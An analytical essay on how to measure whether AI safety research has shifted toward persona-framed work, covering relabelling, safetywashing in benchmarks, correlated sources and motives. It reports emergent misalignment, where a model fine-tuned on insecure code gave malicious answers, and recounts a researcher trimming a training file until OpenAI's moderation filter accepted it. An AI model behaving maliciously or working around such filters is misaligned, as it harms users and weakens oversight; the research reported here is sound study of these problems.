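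If the methods are the same, the analyst can check the measured outcomes to see whether the question is new. Wholly new work is surprisingly hard to find. Even the first emergent misalignment experiment used fine-tuning, a standard method, so a strict coder would classify it as a new question studied with an old method. The analyst should decide in advance how much of a paper must be new for it to count as new work. Authorship is the weakest of the four clues, because a new student can repeat old work under a new label and an established team can start something different.

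### Splitting the change into its parts

To apply these tests to a trend, the analyst follows the teams that were active in the first year. Shared authors, code, models or datasets link each later project to an earlier one. The analyst then compares the methods sections of the linked projects. Abstracts are less useful because authors use them to explain why the work matters, and that explanation changes when a new framing becomes popular. A methods section has to let other researchers repeat the work, so it is harder to rewrite without changing the work.

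The change in the number of projects with a label then has four parts:

change = new projects − ended projects + projects that adopt the label − projects that drop it

In this invented example, no project drops the label.

| | Persona projects |
|---|---|
| First year | 10 |
| Ended | −3 |
| Relabelled | +8 |
| New | +15 |
| Last year | 30 |

The count has tripled from 10 to 30, but relabelling accounts for 8 of the net increase of 20, or 40%. To remove its effect, the analyst should add the 8 projects to the first year if they fitted the definition of persona-framed work all along, which gives a rise from 18 to 30. If they still don't fit it, the analyst should remove them from the last year, which gives a rise from 10 to 22. The increase is 12 either way, but the number of projects grows by two-thirds in the first case and more than doubles in the second.

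If 5 of the 15 new projects come from teams that gave up other work and 10 come from newcomers, only the first 5 are evidence that researchers moved from one subject to another.

### Relabelling in other fields

Nobody seems to have measured relabelling in safety research this way, but economists and political scientists have measured it where a label brings money or public approval. In China, firms that spend enough of their revenue on research and development (R&D) can pay 15% tax on their profits instead of the standard rate, which was 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu and colleagues used tax records to study how firms responded. From 2008 the threshold was 3%, 4% or 6% of revenue, depending on the firm's size, and many firms reported just enough R&D to qualify.

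Chinese accounting rules classify R&D as an administrative expense, so a firm that relabels other administrative expenses as R&D should report less of them. Chen and colleagues found that these other expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds. They found no sign that firms had relabelled other kinds of expense or changed the timing of sales. Using a model fitted to these patterns, they estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. The rest of the response was real, and they estimated that doubling real R&D would raise productivity by 9%.

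The working paper by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018, revised in 2019) gives 30% as relabelling's share of the increase in R&D, not of total R&D. The two measures are easy to confuse, but they can differ considerably. In the invented example above, relabelling accounts for 27% of the final total and 40% of the net increase.

An analyst of safety research can look for a similar trace by checking whether teams that report new persona projects stop reporting activation steering projects. The evidence would be weaker than in the Chinese study, because researchers have limited time and a team that really changes subject also has to drop something. The analyst can distinguish a real change from a new name only by reading the methods sections.

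Foreign aid is a closer parallel, because donors attach labels to project descriptions. Since 1998, donor countries have had a standard marker for aid that helps limit climate change. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, searched the descriptions of 636,962 projects from 21 donors for relevant keywords and checked some by hand. Donors had marked 10,414 projects as climate aid. About 41% of these were clearly related to climate change, 31% clearly were not, and the rest had descriptions too short to tell. The marked projects included a festival of love movies and a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

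The search also found 12,238 climate-related projects without the marker, more than the number that had it. Many of these were about adapting to climate change, which the marker's definition excluded. Still, an analyst who removed the false labels without looking for missing ones would have lowered the total when it should have been raised. The same could happen to an analyst who checks only papers that use the word "persona".

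Later studies suggest the labels did not become much more reliable. Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet's *Are international climate aid really climate-related?* (2023) found that 48.6% of 63,195 projects marked as climate aid between 2002 and 2018 had nothing to do with climate. For *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues rechecked all 5,200 projects that donors reported as adaptation aid for 2012. They judged the labels almost entirely unreliable and attributed this to the lack of independent checks.

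A wrong label doesn't prove that anyone chose it to impress voters. Michaelowa and Michaelowa did find that politics affected how aid projects were labelled. When the share of green members of parliament rose by one percentage point, the share of projects marked as climate aid rose by about 0.1 points, whatever the projects were about. But their models explained at most about 15% of the variation, and confusion about the definition and careless coding also contributed.

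These studies show that relabelling can account for a quarter or more of what carries a popular label, so it is worth reading a sample of methods sections before reporting a shift. Their rates can't be applied directly to safety research, because tax cuts and aid statistics create different incentives from research funding, and the aid studies compare labels with content at one time instead of following projects as their names change.

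### How quickly researchers change direction

With thousands of projects to check, it helps to know which ones to read first. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered grants for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that a grant topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work influenced the decision to apply far more than the size of the grant did. The effect of being in the top percentile for similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

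The exact amount of funding needed to get a researcher to change topics is less certain. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early version of the paper, which estimated a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) also gives $1 million a year but describes the award as only about 65% larger. Dinerstein's example of such a change is a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same research animal and approach.

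If switching topics is costly, a team whose projects all acquire persona labels within a few months, with no new staff or money and no pause in output, has probably changed its vocabulary more than its work. But this pattern is only a reason to read those projects first, because real switches can also be fast. Someone who studies language models needs no new animals or laboratory, and can often try a new question with the same code in a few weeks. Company managers can also reassign people without offering them a grant. A fast change across the whole field is less suspicious than one within a team, because newcomers can produce it without anyone switching.

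According to Dinerstein, Myers measured similarity by how many of the terms in a grant announcement also appeared in a scientist's earlier abstracts. By this measure, two groups that use different words for the same problem would seem far apart, and a scientist who moved between them would appear to have made a large change. Anyone who measures movement in safety research by comparing the wording of abstracts will likewise mistake relabelling for a change of direction.

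Dinerstein also reports that many scientists returned to their main interests after the grant ended, so a team is worth checking again two or three years after it takes up a new subject.

### Capability research under a safety label

Relabelling can also make safety research as a whole look larger than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress in safety. They test for this in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. If models do better on a safety benchmark because they are more capable, a higher score is poor evidence that anyone has specifically improved their safety.

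Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of a set of models on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put each benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that best separates the models. This gave each model *i* a single score:

capability score of *i* = sum over benchmarks *j* of (weight of *j* × score of *i* on *j*)

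The last step was to rank the models by this combined score and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. For 26 chat models, the combined score captured about 71% of the variation on the capability benchmarks. The table gives some of the correlations. All the safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
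|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

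For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They describe some safety areas as cases of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

The choice of measure can matter more than the subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being better calibrated. The Brier score may still be useful for comparing two techniques on the same model. Ren and colleagues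 accept this but argue that people tend to stop following such restrictions once a benchmark becomes popular.

Khoja (2024), a co-author, summarized the argument in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* and recommended working on problems that greater capabilities alone won't solve. A commenter objected that the correlations reflect the history of particular models as much as the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable, but developers have also applied more safety research to them, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusually strong safeguards. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't show cause and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

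Another commenter pointed out that a correlation ignores how much the scores vary. If the best and worst models differ by one point on a safety benchmark, nobody can advertise much progress on it, even if its scores closely track capability. The co-author largely accepted this too.

Later tests support the main finding but suggest caution about individual results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior often had stronger correlations with capability benchmarks than with others that supposedly measured the same thing. To check whether a benchmark has the wrong label, they calculated:

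relabelling statistic = average correlation with benchmarks for the proposed concept − average correlation with benchmarks for the current one

These results ignore whether each correlation was positive or negative. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the result was 0.15 in favor of reasoning. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. By contrast, a benchmark of excessive refusals clearly fitted its own label better than any capability label.

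An analyst could use the same test on a new persona benchmark. If the benchmark ranks models almost exactly as an older sycophancy benchmark does, it probably adds little beyond a new name. The two benchmarks should use different formats, because Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, such as having a language model grade the answers, predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

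The test also needs many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two benchmarks, one for judging whether an AI agent has acted unsafely and one for refusing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models, suggesting a trade-off, but 0.02 among 18. About a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

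Even a reliable correlation describes a benchmark, not the projects that use it. A team that reports a higher TruthfulQA score may have changed only the model's honesty or switched to a larger model. The analyst can learn which from the methods section and should record whether the comparison used the same underlying model.

### Activation steering and the word "persona"

Persona vectors are a good case for these tests because activation steering was established before the word "persona" became common in safety research. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that personality traits correspond to the same kind of directions in a model's activations that other steering research uses, and mentions an early blog post that demonstrated steering in the style of a persona. Without the label, the central method would be hard to tell from earlier steering.

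The data and outcomes changed more, since researchers start from a written description of a trait and can use the vectors to track changes in a model's character. Overlap in authorship with activation engineering also suggests some continuity. The project is best described as an old method applied to a new question. Counting it as wholly new would exaggerate the shift, but its new uses make it more than relabelled work.

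Persona vectors also support the idea that a new name can change which experiments people think of running, which is the best argument against treating names as superficial. The textbook describes later work that used the Big Five, psychologists' standard personality dimensions. The researchers extracted two vectors for each dimension, one for each end of the scale, and combined the ten to control several traits at once. Someone who thought of steering only as a way to control refusals would have had little reason to try this.

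*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes an experiment directly relevant to safetywashing. Researchers would change a model's personality and run both a safety benchmark and a test of general knowledge. If the safety score changed while the knowledge score stayed the same, the safety benchmark would probably be measuring something besides capability. The experiment doesn't depend on comparing many models with different histories, so it avoids one of the main objections to correlations. Researchers would still have to check the knowledge score each time, because changing a model's personality can also affect its capabilities.

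An analyst can account for the influence of names by checking relabelled projects again after a year or two. If 3 of the 8 relabelled projects in the invented example have since run experiments that depend on the persona idea, each should count as reinterpreted work from its first such experiment and as relabelled work before that. To test whether the new name led to these experiments, the analyst can compare the teams with others that used the same method but kept the old name. If both groups began similar experiments at about the same time, the new name probably didn't cause them.

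## Combining sources that share the same errors

If grants, papers, company publications, job postings and annual reviews all indicate a rise in persona-framed work, they may be closer to two independent pieces of evidence than five, because the people who produce each source rely on the others. Grants pay for papers, compilers fill annual reviews with those papers, and funders consult reviews and similar lists when they choose the next grants.

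### How one decision reaches several sources

An analyst could find the growth of Timaeus, a group that studies how structures form inside a model during training, in two grant databases, a count of papers and an annual review, but would be looking at the same few people each time. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that $143,000 from four people in its program got the group started in August 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totaling $1,557,000. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists it under a heading with 14 outputs. Timaeus has since merged with another organization, Resolution, and received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far.

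A funder's preferences can spread in the same way. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 research areas and acknowledged a bias toward areas its evaluators knew. One area was "black-box LLM psychology", which includes questions such as whether language models have stable values. The call set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and encouraged applicants with a choice to pick something else. If psychology papers later outnumber conceptual ones, this one call may be part of the reason, and it will also affect the grant totals and the annual reviews. The 2025 review, which Coefficient Giving funded, lists Open Philanthropy's post about the research directions it wanted to fund as a research output.

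Funding calls also draw on companies' research ideas. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs The Alignment Project with partners that include Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants to lists of ideas by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Project listings can also influence funding. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of safety projects meant to help funders find work to support.

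| Source | What it partly depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and grants | Company agendas, public lists of projects | The AI Security Institute's links to company lists |
| Job postings | Grants | Open Philanthropy's offer to pay for new organizations and academic labs |
| Papers | Grants, company priorities | The work of Timaeus |
| Company publications | Company priorities | Papers that also enter general paper counts |
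| Annual reviews | All of the above except job postings | 21 outputs listed under Anthropic in 2025 |

A shift can be real even though these sources depend on each other. If a funder pays for persona research and people do it, the papers are good evidence that the funding led to research. The problem is the errors that the sources share. For instance, none of them fully covers unreleased research, so their agreement can't show that unreleased research moved in the same direction.

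A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If *n* sources have errors of similar size, and the average correlation between those errors is *c*, then:

equivalent number of independent sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent sources. At that correlation, no number of sources would be equivalent to more than two independent ones.

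Nobody knows how strongly the sources' errors are correlated for safety research, but an analyst can look for causes of the correlation by recording the funder, funding call and research group behind each item, then recalculating every series without the largest call or group. If the rise disappears from all five series, they all reflected one decision. The analyst may have to trace several grants, because a call can produce grants that support other grants. For example, Good Ventures, a foundation that acts on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists $1.1 million to Redwood Research for collaborations with outside researchers whose projects relate to the 2025 call.

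### Lags during a real shift

Sources can also differ when a shift is real, because it shows up in them at different times. A funder's call for proposals comes early. Employers then advertise jobs, grants appear in databases, researchers post preprints, and those preprints appear in an annual review.

Some of these lags are documented. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* says applications opened on July 30, 2025, and applicants would hear the outcome between November 5 and 19. The public learned which projects had won only when the AI Security Institute published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) covered the announcement on February 20, 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened and about three months after the planned decisions.

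Papers funded by a grant call take longer to appear than the funder's post about it. Open Philanthropy closed its 2025 call to new applicants on April 15, with a grace period for late applications. It aimed to answer first inquiries within two weeks and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. Someone who applied on the last day and spent two weeks on the full proposal would have had an answer around mid-July. Projects typically last six months to two years, so this one would have ended between January 2026 and July 2027. The 2025 review covers work up to November 30, 2025, so it could include the funder's post about the call but few of the papers that the call paid for.

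In the invented example below, persona-framed work rises from 10% to 20% of new calls in January 2025. Job postings follow after two months, grant lists after seven and preprints after eighteen.

| Share of persona-framed work | July 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for proposals | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Job postings | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Grant lists | 10% | 20% | 20% |
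| Preprints | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Latest annual review | 10% | 10% | 14% |

The review reaches only 14% because its last edition combines seven months of preprints from before the change with five from after it. In January 2026, one analyst could cite calls and grants as evidence of a shift while another cited preprints and the review as evidence against it. They could resolve the disagreement by comparing preprints with the calls of eighteen months earlier. If preprints still haven't shifted two years after the calls, the projects probably failed, turned into something else or stayed unpublished.

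Relabelling should produce a different pattern, with all five sources jumping at once, because people can adopt a new word in job postings, proposals and papers in the same month. A simultaneous jump is a reason to read the papers' methods sections to check whether the work itself changed.

The order also depends on where a shift begins. A company can start a project without a call for proposals, and a surprising result can attract researchers who already have funding. Emergent misalignment went from its first report to 17 listed outputs within one edition of the annual review, which is faster than most grant programs could manage.

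A data series can also stop when a program ends, as with the Long-Term Future Fund. The AI Security Institute announced in February that applications for another round would open in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

### Estimating how many papers are missing

Capture–recapture can estimate how many papers a search has missed. Ecologists devised it to count wild animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, catch a second batch and see what fraction of it has marks. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied the idea to literature searches by comparing two lists of papers:

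estimated total = papers on list A × papers on list B / papers on both lists

Suppose list A has 120 papers, list B has 90, and 60 papers are on both. List A contains two-thirds of the papers on list B. If it also contains two-thirds of all papers, there must be 180 in total. The two lists together contain 150 different papers, so about 30 are missing from both. Spoor and colleagues also give a version for small samples, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives 179.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 161 to 198, so the number missing could be from about 11 to 48.

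Spoor and colleagues searched one medical journal for reports of clinical trials, both through a database and by hand. They estimated that there were 160 reports and that the two searches together had missed only two. Their task was much easier than finding safety papers because they had only one journal to search and a clear definition of what they wanted.

The method rests on four assumptions:

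- Both lists cover the same field and the same dates.
- The analyst recognizes every paper that is on both lists. Overlooking 5 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 180 to 196.
- Being on one list doesn't affect a paper's chance of being on the other.
- Every paper has the same chance of getting onto a given list.

The last assumption often fails, since compilers find well-known groups more easily than newcomers. Here are the same invented lists, divided by who wrote the papers:

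| Papers by | List A | List B | Both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established safety groups | 80 | 70 | 56 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 20 | 4 | 200 |
| All authors, in one calculation | 120 | 90 | 60 | 180 |

Estimating the two groups separately raises the total from 180 papers to 300, and the number missing from 30 to 150. Even if the two compilers never spoke to each other, their lists overlap too much because both found the same easy-to-find papers. The estimate for the harder-to-find papers is uncertain because it depends on only four that appear in both lists. A small-sample version of the estimate puts that group at about 171, with a range of roughly 60 to 280. Still, splitting the papers shows that the single estimate of 180 could be far too low.

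Copying between lists has a similar effect. The 2025 review used several other people's collections of links. If 20 of the 60 shared papers are on list B only because its compiler took them from list A, they are not evidence of how many papers exist. Without them, list B has 70 papers, 40 of them shared, and the estimate rises from 180 to 210. The opposite error occurs when a compiler leaves out papers because another list already has them. If the true total is 180 and the compiler of list B skipped 15 of the 60 shared papers for that reason, the estimate would be 200.

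In *Recapture or Precapture*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call items that pass from one list to another "precaptured". Their data covered 192,551 people with drug problems in England who appeared on lists of people in treatment, under arrest or on probation. The lists were not independent, because criminal justice officials refer people to treatment. Four statistical models with different assumptions about the links between lists all fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of people with drug problems ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

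A third list helps only if the analyst knows how each list was compiled. The choice of model also affects estimates of how many articles a literature search missed. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes one search for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127.

No version of the method can count work that nobody released. *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web* (Khabsa and Giles, 2014) compared two academic search engines and estimated that at least 114 million English-language scholarly documents were online. It called this a lower bound because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other. But a report that stays on a company's internal network can't appear in either, so the estimate would be the same whether the company wrote 10 such reports or 1,000.

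### From raw shares to a range

An analyst can apply the main corrections in sequence to see how much each changes the answer. In an invented dataset, 20 of 200 safety papers are persona-framed in 2022 and 120 of 600 in 2026, so the raw share rises from 10% to 20%.

Sampling error comes first. Even if nothing about the field had changed, the number of persona papers would vary from year to year by chance. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is:

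√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 600) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 5 points, so the rise is between 5 and 15 points. With a tenth as many papers (2 of 20 and 12 of 60), the margin would be 17 points, and the change could range from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 27. With counts that small, the analyst could stop here and report that the direction is unknown.

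If coders have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 in both years, correcting for misclassification with the earlier formula lowers the 2022 share to 6.7% and leaves the 2026 share at 20%. The estimated rise grows to 13 points, with a range from 6 to 20. This range assumes the error rates are known exactly, and estimating them from a small validation sample would widen it. Coding errors are unlikely to have produced the whole rise, because specificity would have had to fall from 0.95 to about 0.84 between the two years. A validation sample of reasonable size from each year should reveal a drop that large.

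The last correction is for unequal publication rates. The table adjusts the corrected shares, assuming that persona projects could be anywhere from half to twice as likely as other projects to become public. The shares are best estimates, while the changes from the second row on include sampling error.

| Step | 2022 | 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 10% | 20% | +10 |
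| Sampling error | 10% | 20% | +5 to +15 |
| Misclassification | 6.7% | 20% | +6 to +20 |
| Unequal publication rates, same bias in both years | 3% to 12.5% | 11% to 33% | +4 to +32 |
| Unequal publication rates, bias free to change | 3% to 12.5% | 11% to 33% | −11 to +37 |

Publication rates matter most by far. Allowing their bias to change over time widens the range from 14 points to 48, and the direction of the shift is uncertain only in that case. On the best estimates alone, the relative publication rate of persona work would have to rise 3.5-fold to explain the whole increase. With sampling error included, a much smaller change casts doubt on the increase. If persona projects were as likely as others to be published in 2022 and twice as likely in 2026, the best estimate is still a rise of 4 points, but the range runs from −2 to +11.

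Adding more papers would reduce sampling error but not publication bias. Adding an annual review would not help much either, because its compilers use only public information.

### A reporting checklist

Readers need six pieces of information to judge a claim about a portfolio shift. The analyst should write down the sixth before counting, because an awkward result is easy to explain away afterwards.

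| What to report | Entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|
| Unit | Papers, with different versions of the same paper counted once |
| Inclusion rule | The written definitions of "safety" and "persona-framed", identical for both years |
| Dates | First release in 2022 or 2026, and the day of the search |
| Denominator | All safety papers from the same search: 200 and 600 |
| Range | +6 to +20 points for published work; +4 to +32 for all work if publication bias stayed the same; −11 to +37 if it could have changed |
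| Result that would have counted against the claim | A range for published work that included zero, or no earlier rise in calls and job postings |

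## Separating a change of ideas from a commercial motive

An analyst who has ruled out relabelling still has to explain why researchers took up persona-framed work. The move is framing-driven if they changed their research because their view of what advanced AI is like changed, and commercially driven if they did so because the new work serves a product, its customers or its revenue. The distinction helps predict whether the work will continue, since research that follows from a view of AI should survive a change of business plan, but research for a chatbot might not.

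### Five possible causes

New ideas or commercial motives may explain a shift in research, but researchers may also have responded to a surprising experiment, to models that became easier to study, or to funders who wanted the work. The table shows what to expect if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Timing | Who moves first | Questions studied | If the product need disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
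| New view of AI | Gradual, after influential essays | People who read and argue about theory, whoever employs them | What characters a model can enact, and whether anything else drives it | Work continues |
| Product needs | Around launches and users' complaints | Companies with popular chatbots | Tone, users' satisfaction, control over traits | Work shrinks |
| Surprising result | Within months of the result | Anyone who already has suitable methods | Why it happens and how to prevent it | Work continues until the puzzle loses interest |
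| Easier access | After a company releases a model or a training service | Universities and small nonprofits | Whatever the new tools make cheap | Work continues while access lasts |
| Funders' preferences | Months or years after a call for proposals | Grant recipients | Topics named in the call | Work continues while the money lasts |

Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it does little to separate the causes in 2025, when all five were active within a few months. Essays about simulated characters had been circulating since 2022. Betley and colleagues published the insecure-code result in February 2025. Open Philanthropy's call, which included the psychology of language models, closed to new applicants in April. That spring OpenAI had trouble with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and by June other researchers had released small open models that showed emergent misalignment.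 A persona paper from that summer could be a response to any of these.

The last column would best separate a change of ideas from a commercial motive. But the companies that do much of this research still sell chatbots, so nobody can yet observe what they would study if they didn't.

### Why the motives overlap

One project can serve both motives. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to show fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded these traits. The model beat a comparison model with the same computing power on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating, health advice and other behavior. A safety researcher can value the drop in deception and a product manager the better health advice, so the results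 don't show which motive led to the project.

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), which explains why the company trains its assistant to have traits such as curiosity, argues that successful alignment work should make models more valuable to people. If that is right, a successful safety project would be expected to help the product whether it came from a change of ideas or a commercial motive, so its commercial value is not evidence of a commercial motive.

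The overlap also makes it impossible to divide the credit neatly. Suppose that a company has ten persona projects (the figures are invented):

| What keeps the project going | Projects |
|---|---|
| Either motive would be enough | 2 |
| It needs both motives | 5 |
| Only the view of AI | 2 |
| Only the product | 1 |

Six of the ten projects would end if the product need disappeared, and seven would end if the researchers gave up the persona framing. It is therefore correct to attribute 60% of the projects to the product and 70% to the framing, even though the two add up to more than 100%. An analyst should ask what would happen without one of the motives, because for seven of the projects there is no answer to which motive is "really" responsible.

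### What a causal claim needs

Since nobody can rerun history without chatbots, the best substitutes are a comparison group that lacks one of the motives and a dated event that changes only one of them. Ideally an analyst has both the group and the event. In another invented example, several companies launch their first chatbots in January 2025, which is the event, and universities are the comparison group because they have nothing to sell.

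| | Persona share, 2024 | Persona share, 2026 | Change in percentage points | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10% | 25% | +15 | 2.5 |
| Universities | 4% | 12% | +8 | 3 |

If the companies' share would otherwise have risen by 8 points, as the universities' did, product needs added 7 points. But if it would otherwise have tripled, as the universities' also did, it would have reached 30%, and product needs seem to have reduced persona work by 5 points. Figures for several earlier years would show whether the two groups normally change by similar amounts or by similar factors. Without those figures, an analyst can get either result depending on which assumption they use.

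The publication of the insecure-code result is the best real event so far for separating a change of ideas from a commercial motive, because it changed what researchers knew about models without changing what customers wanted. Researchers at OpenAI, Imperial College London and elsewhere released follow-up studies within four months, about as fast as the surprise explanation predicts.

OpenAI's trouble with flattery occurred in the same four months, but the design of its study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, helps separate the two events. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the insecure-code effect and tested their models on 44 questions from Betley and colleagues. The paper mentions sycophancy in its introduction, as one example of unwanted behavior. The insecure-code result evidently shaped the experiments, though worry about the product may still have helped the team get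 time and computing power.

### How the insecure-code result came about

Betley and Evans work at Truthful AI, a nonprofit that Evans started in Berkeley in 2022. They told Quanta Magazine that they had set out to learn how much models know about themselves (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). They first trained models on risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The training data never used words like "risk", but a model trained on it described its own approach as bold.

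The researchers next ran the same kind of test on a model trained to write insecure code. It rated the security of its code 15 out of 100, which was fair. When they asked about its alignment with human values, it gave itself only 40. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist married to Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe. It refused, but then gave malicious answers to some harmless questions. Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding".

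The discovery depended on access as well as luck. OpenAI's moderation system rejected the first training file, and Betley had to remove suspicious-looking examples until it accepted the rest, which left about 6,000. With 2,000, the effect would have been so weak that the team would probably have missed it. The choice of model mattered just as much, because GPT-4o mini, the smaller version, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked for code.

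In an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggested that training had rewarded malicious behavior in code while nothing pushed the model to stay aligned elsewhere. That explanation doesn't require personas. OpenAI's researchers proposed the persona explanation in June.

So the discovery that did most to popularize persona-framed work came from neither the persona framing nor a product need. The framing may have had some indirect influence, since asking a model to describe itself already means treating it a little like a character. Commerce also had an indirect role, because the team depended on a training service that OpenAI sells. An analyst should record whether a product made an experiment possible separately from whether the experiment had a commercial motive.

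### Reasons given at the time and reasons given later

People tend to give better-sounding reasons for their decisions as time passes and they learn which of their projects mattered and what others thought of them. An analyst should therefore record when each reason was stated and compare that with the date of the decision. The best evidence is in proposals, plans and job descriptions written before the decision. Published explanations are almost always written after it.

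*Claude's Character*, for example, is the earliest detailed statement of Anthropic's reasons for character training, although it dates from June 2024, after the release of Claude 3, the company's first model trained this way. Anthropic wrote it because people had become curious about Claude 3's personality. It acknowledged that character could look like a product feature, but argued that a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations, which makes good character a core goal of alignment. Many users found Claude 3 more engaging, and Anthropic thought that character training might be part of the reason. It denied that engagement had been the main goal, and added that a model too eager to be engaging would have a bad character.

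If we take this at face value, an idea drove the work, but it was not the idea in *Simulators*. The 2024 explanation starts from the observation that people we admire do more than avoid harm. It contains no argument that a language model learns a repertoire of characters and that training selects one of them. Anyone who cites it as evidence that the persona framing changed Anthropic's research is reading a later theory into it.

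That theory appeared in Anthropic's own publications by 2026. In January the company released a new version of its constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call it a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. In *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Axios described it as a bet that a model trained to reason about values will be safer than one that only follows guardrails. A month later, Marks and colleagues wrote that the constitution "can be viewed" as an attempt to create a new kind of character for a model to draw on.

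This wording is an interpretation, not a report of why anyone wrote the document. It may still be close to the truth. Chris Olah is an author of both texts, so at least one contributor to the constitution probably had the persona idea in mind. Marks and colleagues also say they have found the idea useful over the past few years, but they don't name a decision it changed. A dated example of such a decision would be much stronger evidence.

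OpenAI's reasons are clearer because the published method shows where the label came from. The researchers used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after harmful training, tested the top 1,000 by strengthening each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. They looked at which texts activated those ten only after selecting them. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona. They were not searching for personas, but they had built the tool from pre-training text because they expected the important features to form at that stage, as the persona account also holds.

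OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the company's summary of the work, states that the work aims to understand misalignment and build an early-warning system for it. The persona view comes at the end, as the conclusion that researchers can predict the effect of training by asking what sort of person would excel at the task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

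| Work | Earliest public reason | Later interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Character training for Claude 3 | Good traits guide a model in new situations (2024) | Users' enjoyment of Claude 3, in outsiders' retellings |
| Insecure-code experiment | Test what models know about themselves | Evidence that training selects a persona (2026) |
| OpenAI's study of features | Explain and detect emergent misalignment (2025) | Evidence that training selects a persona (2026) |
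| Claude's 2026 constitution | Set out the intended values and behavior (January 2026) | A new kind of character for the model to draw on (February 2026) |

### Tracing citations to framing texts

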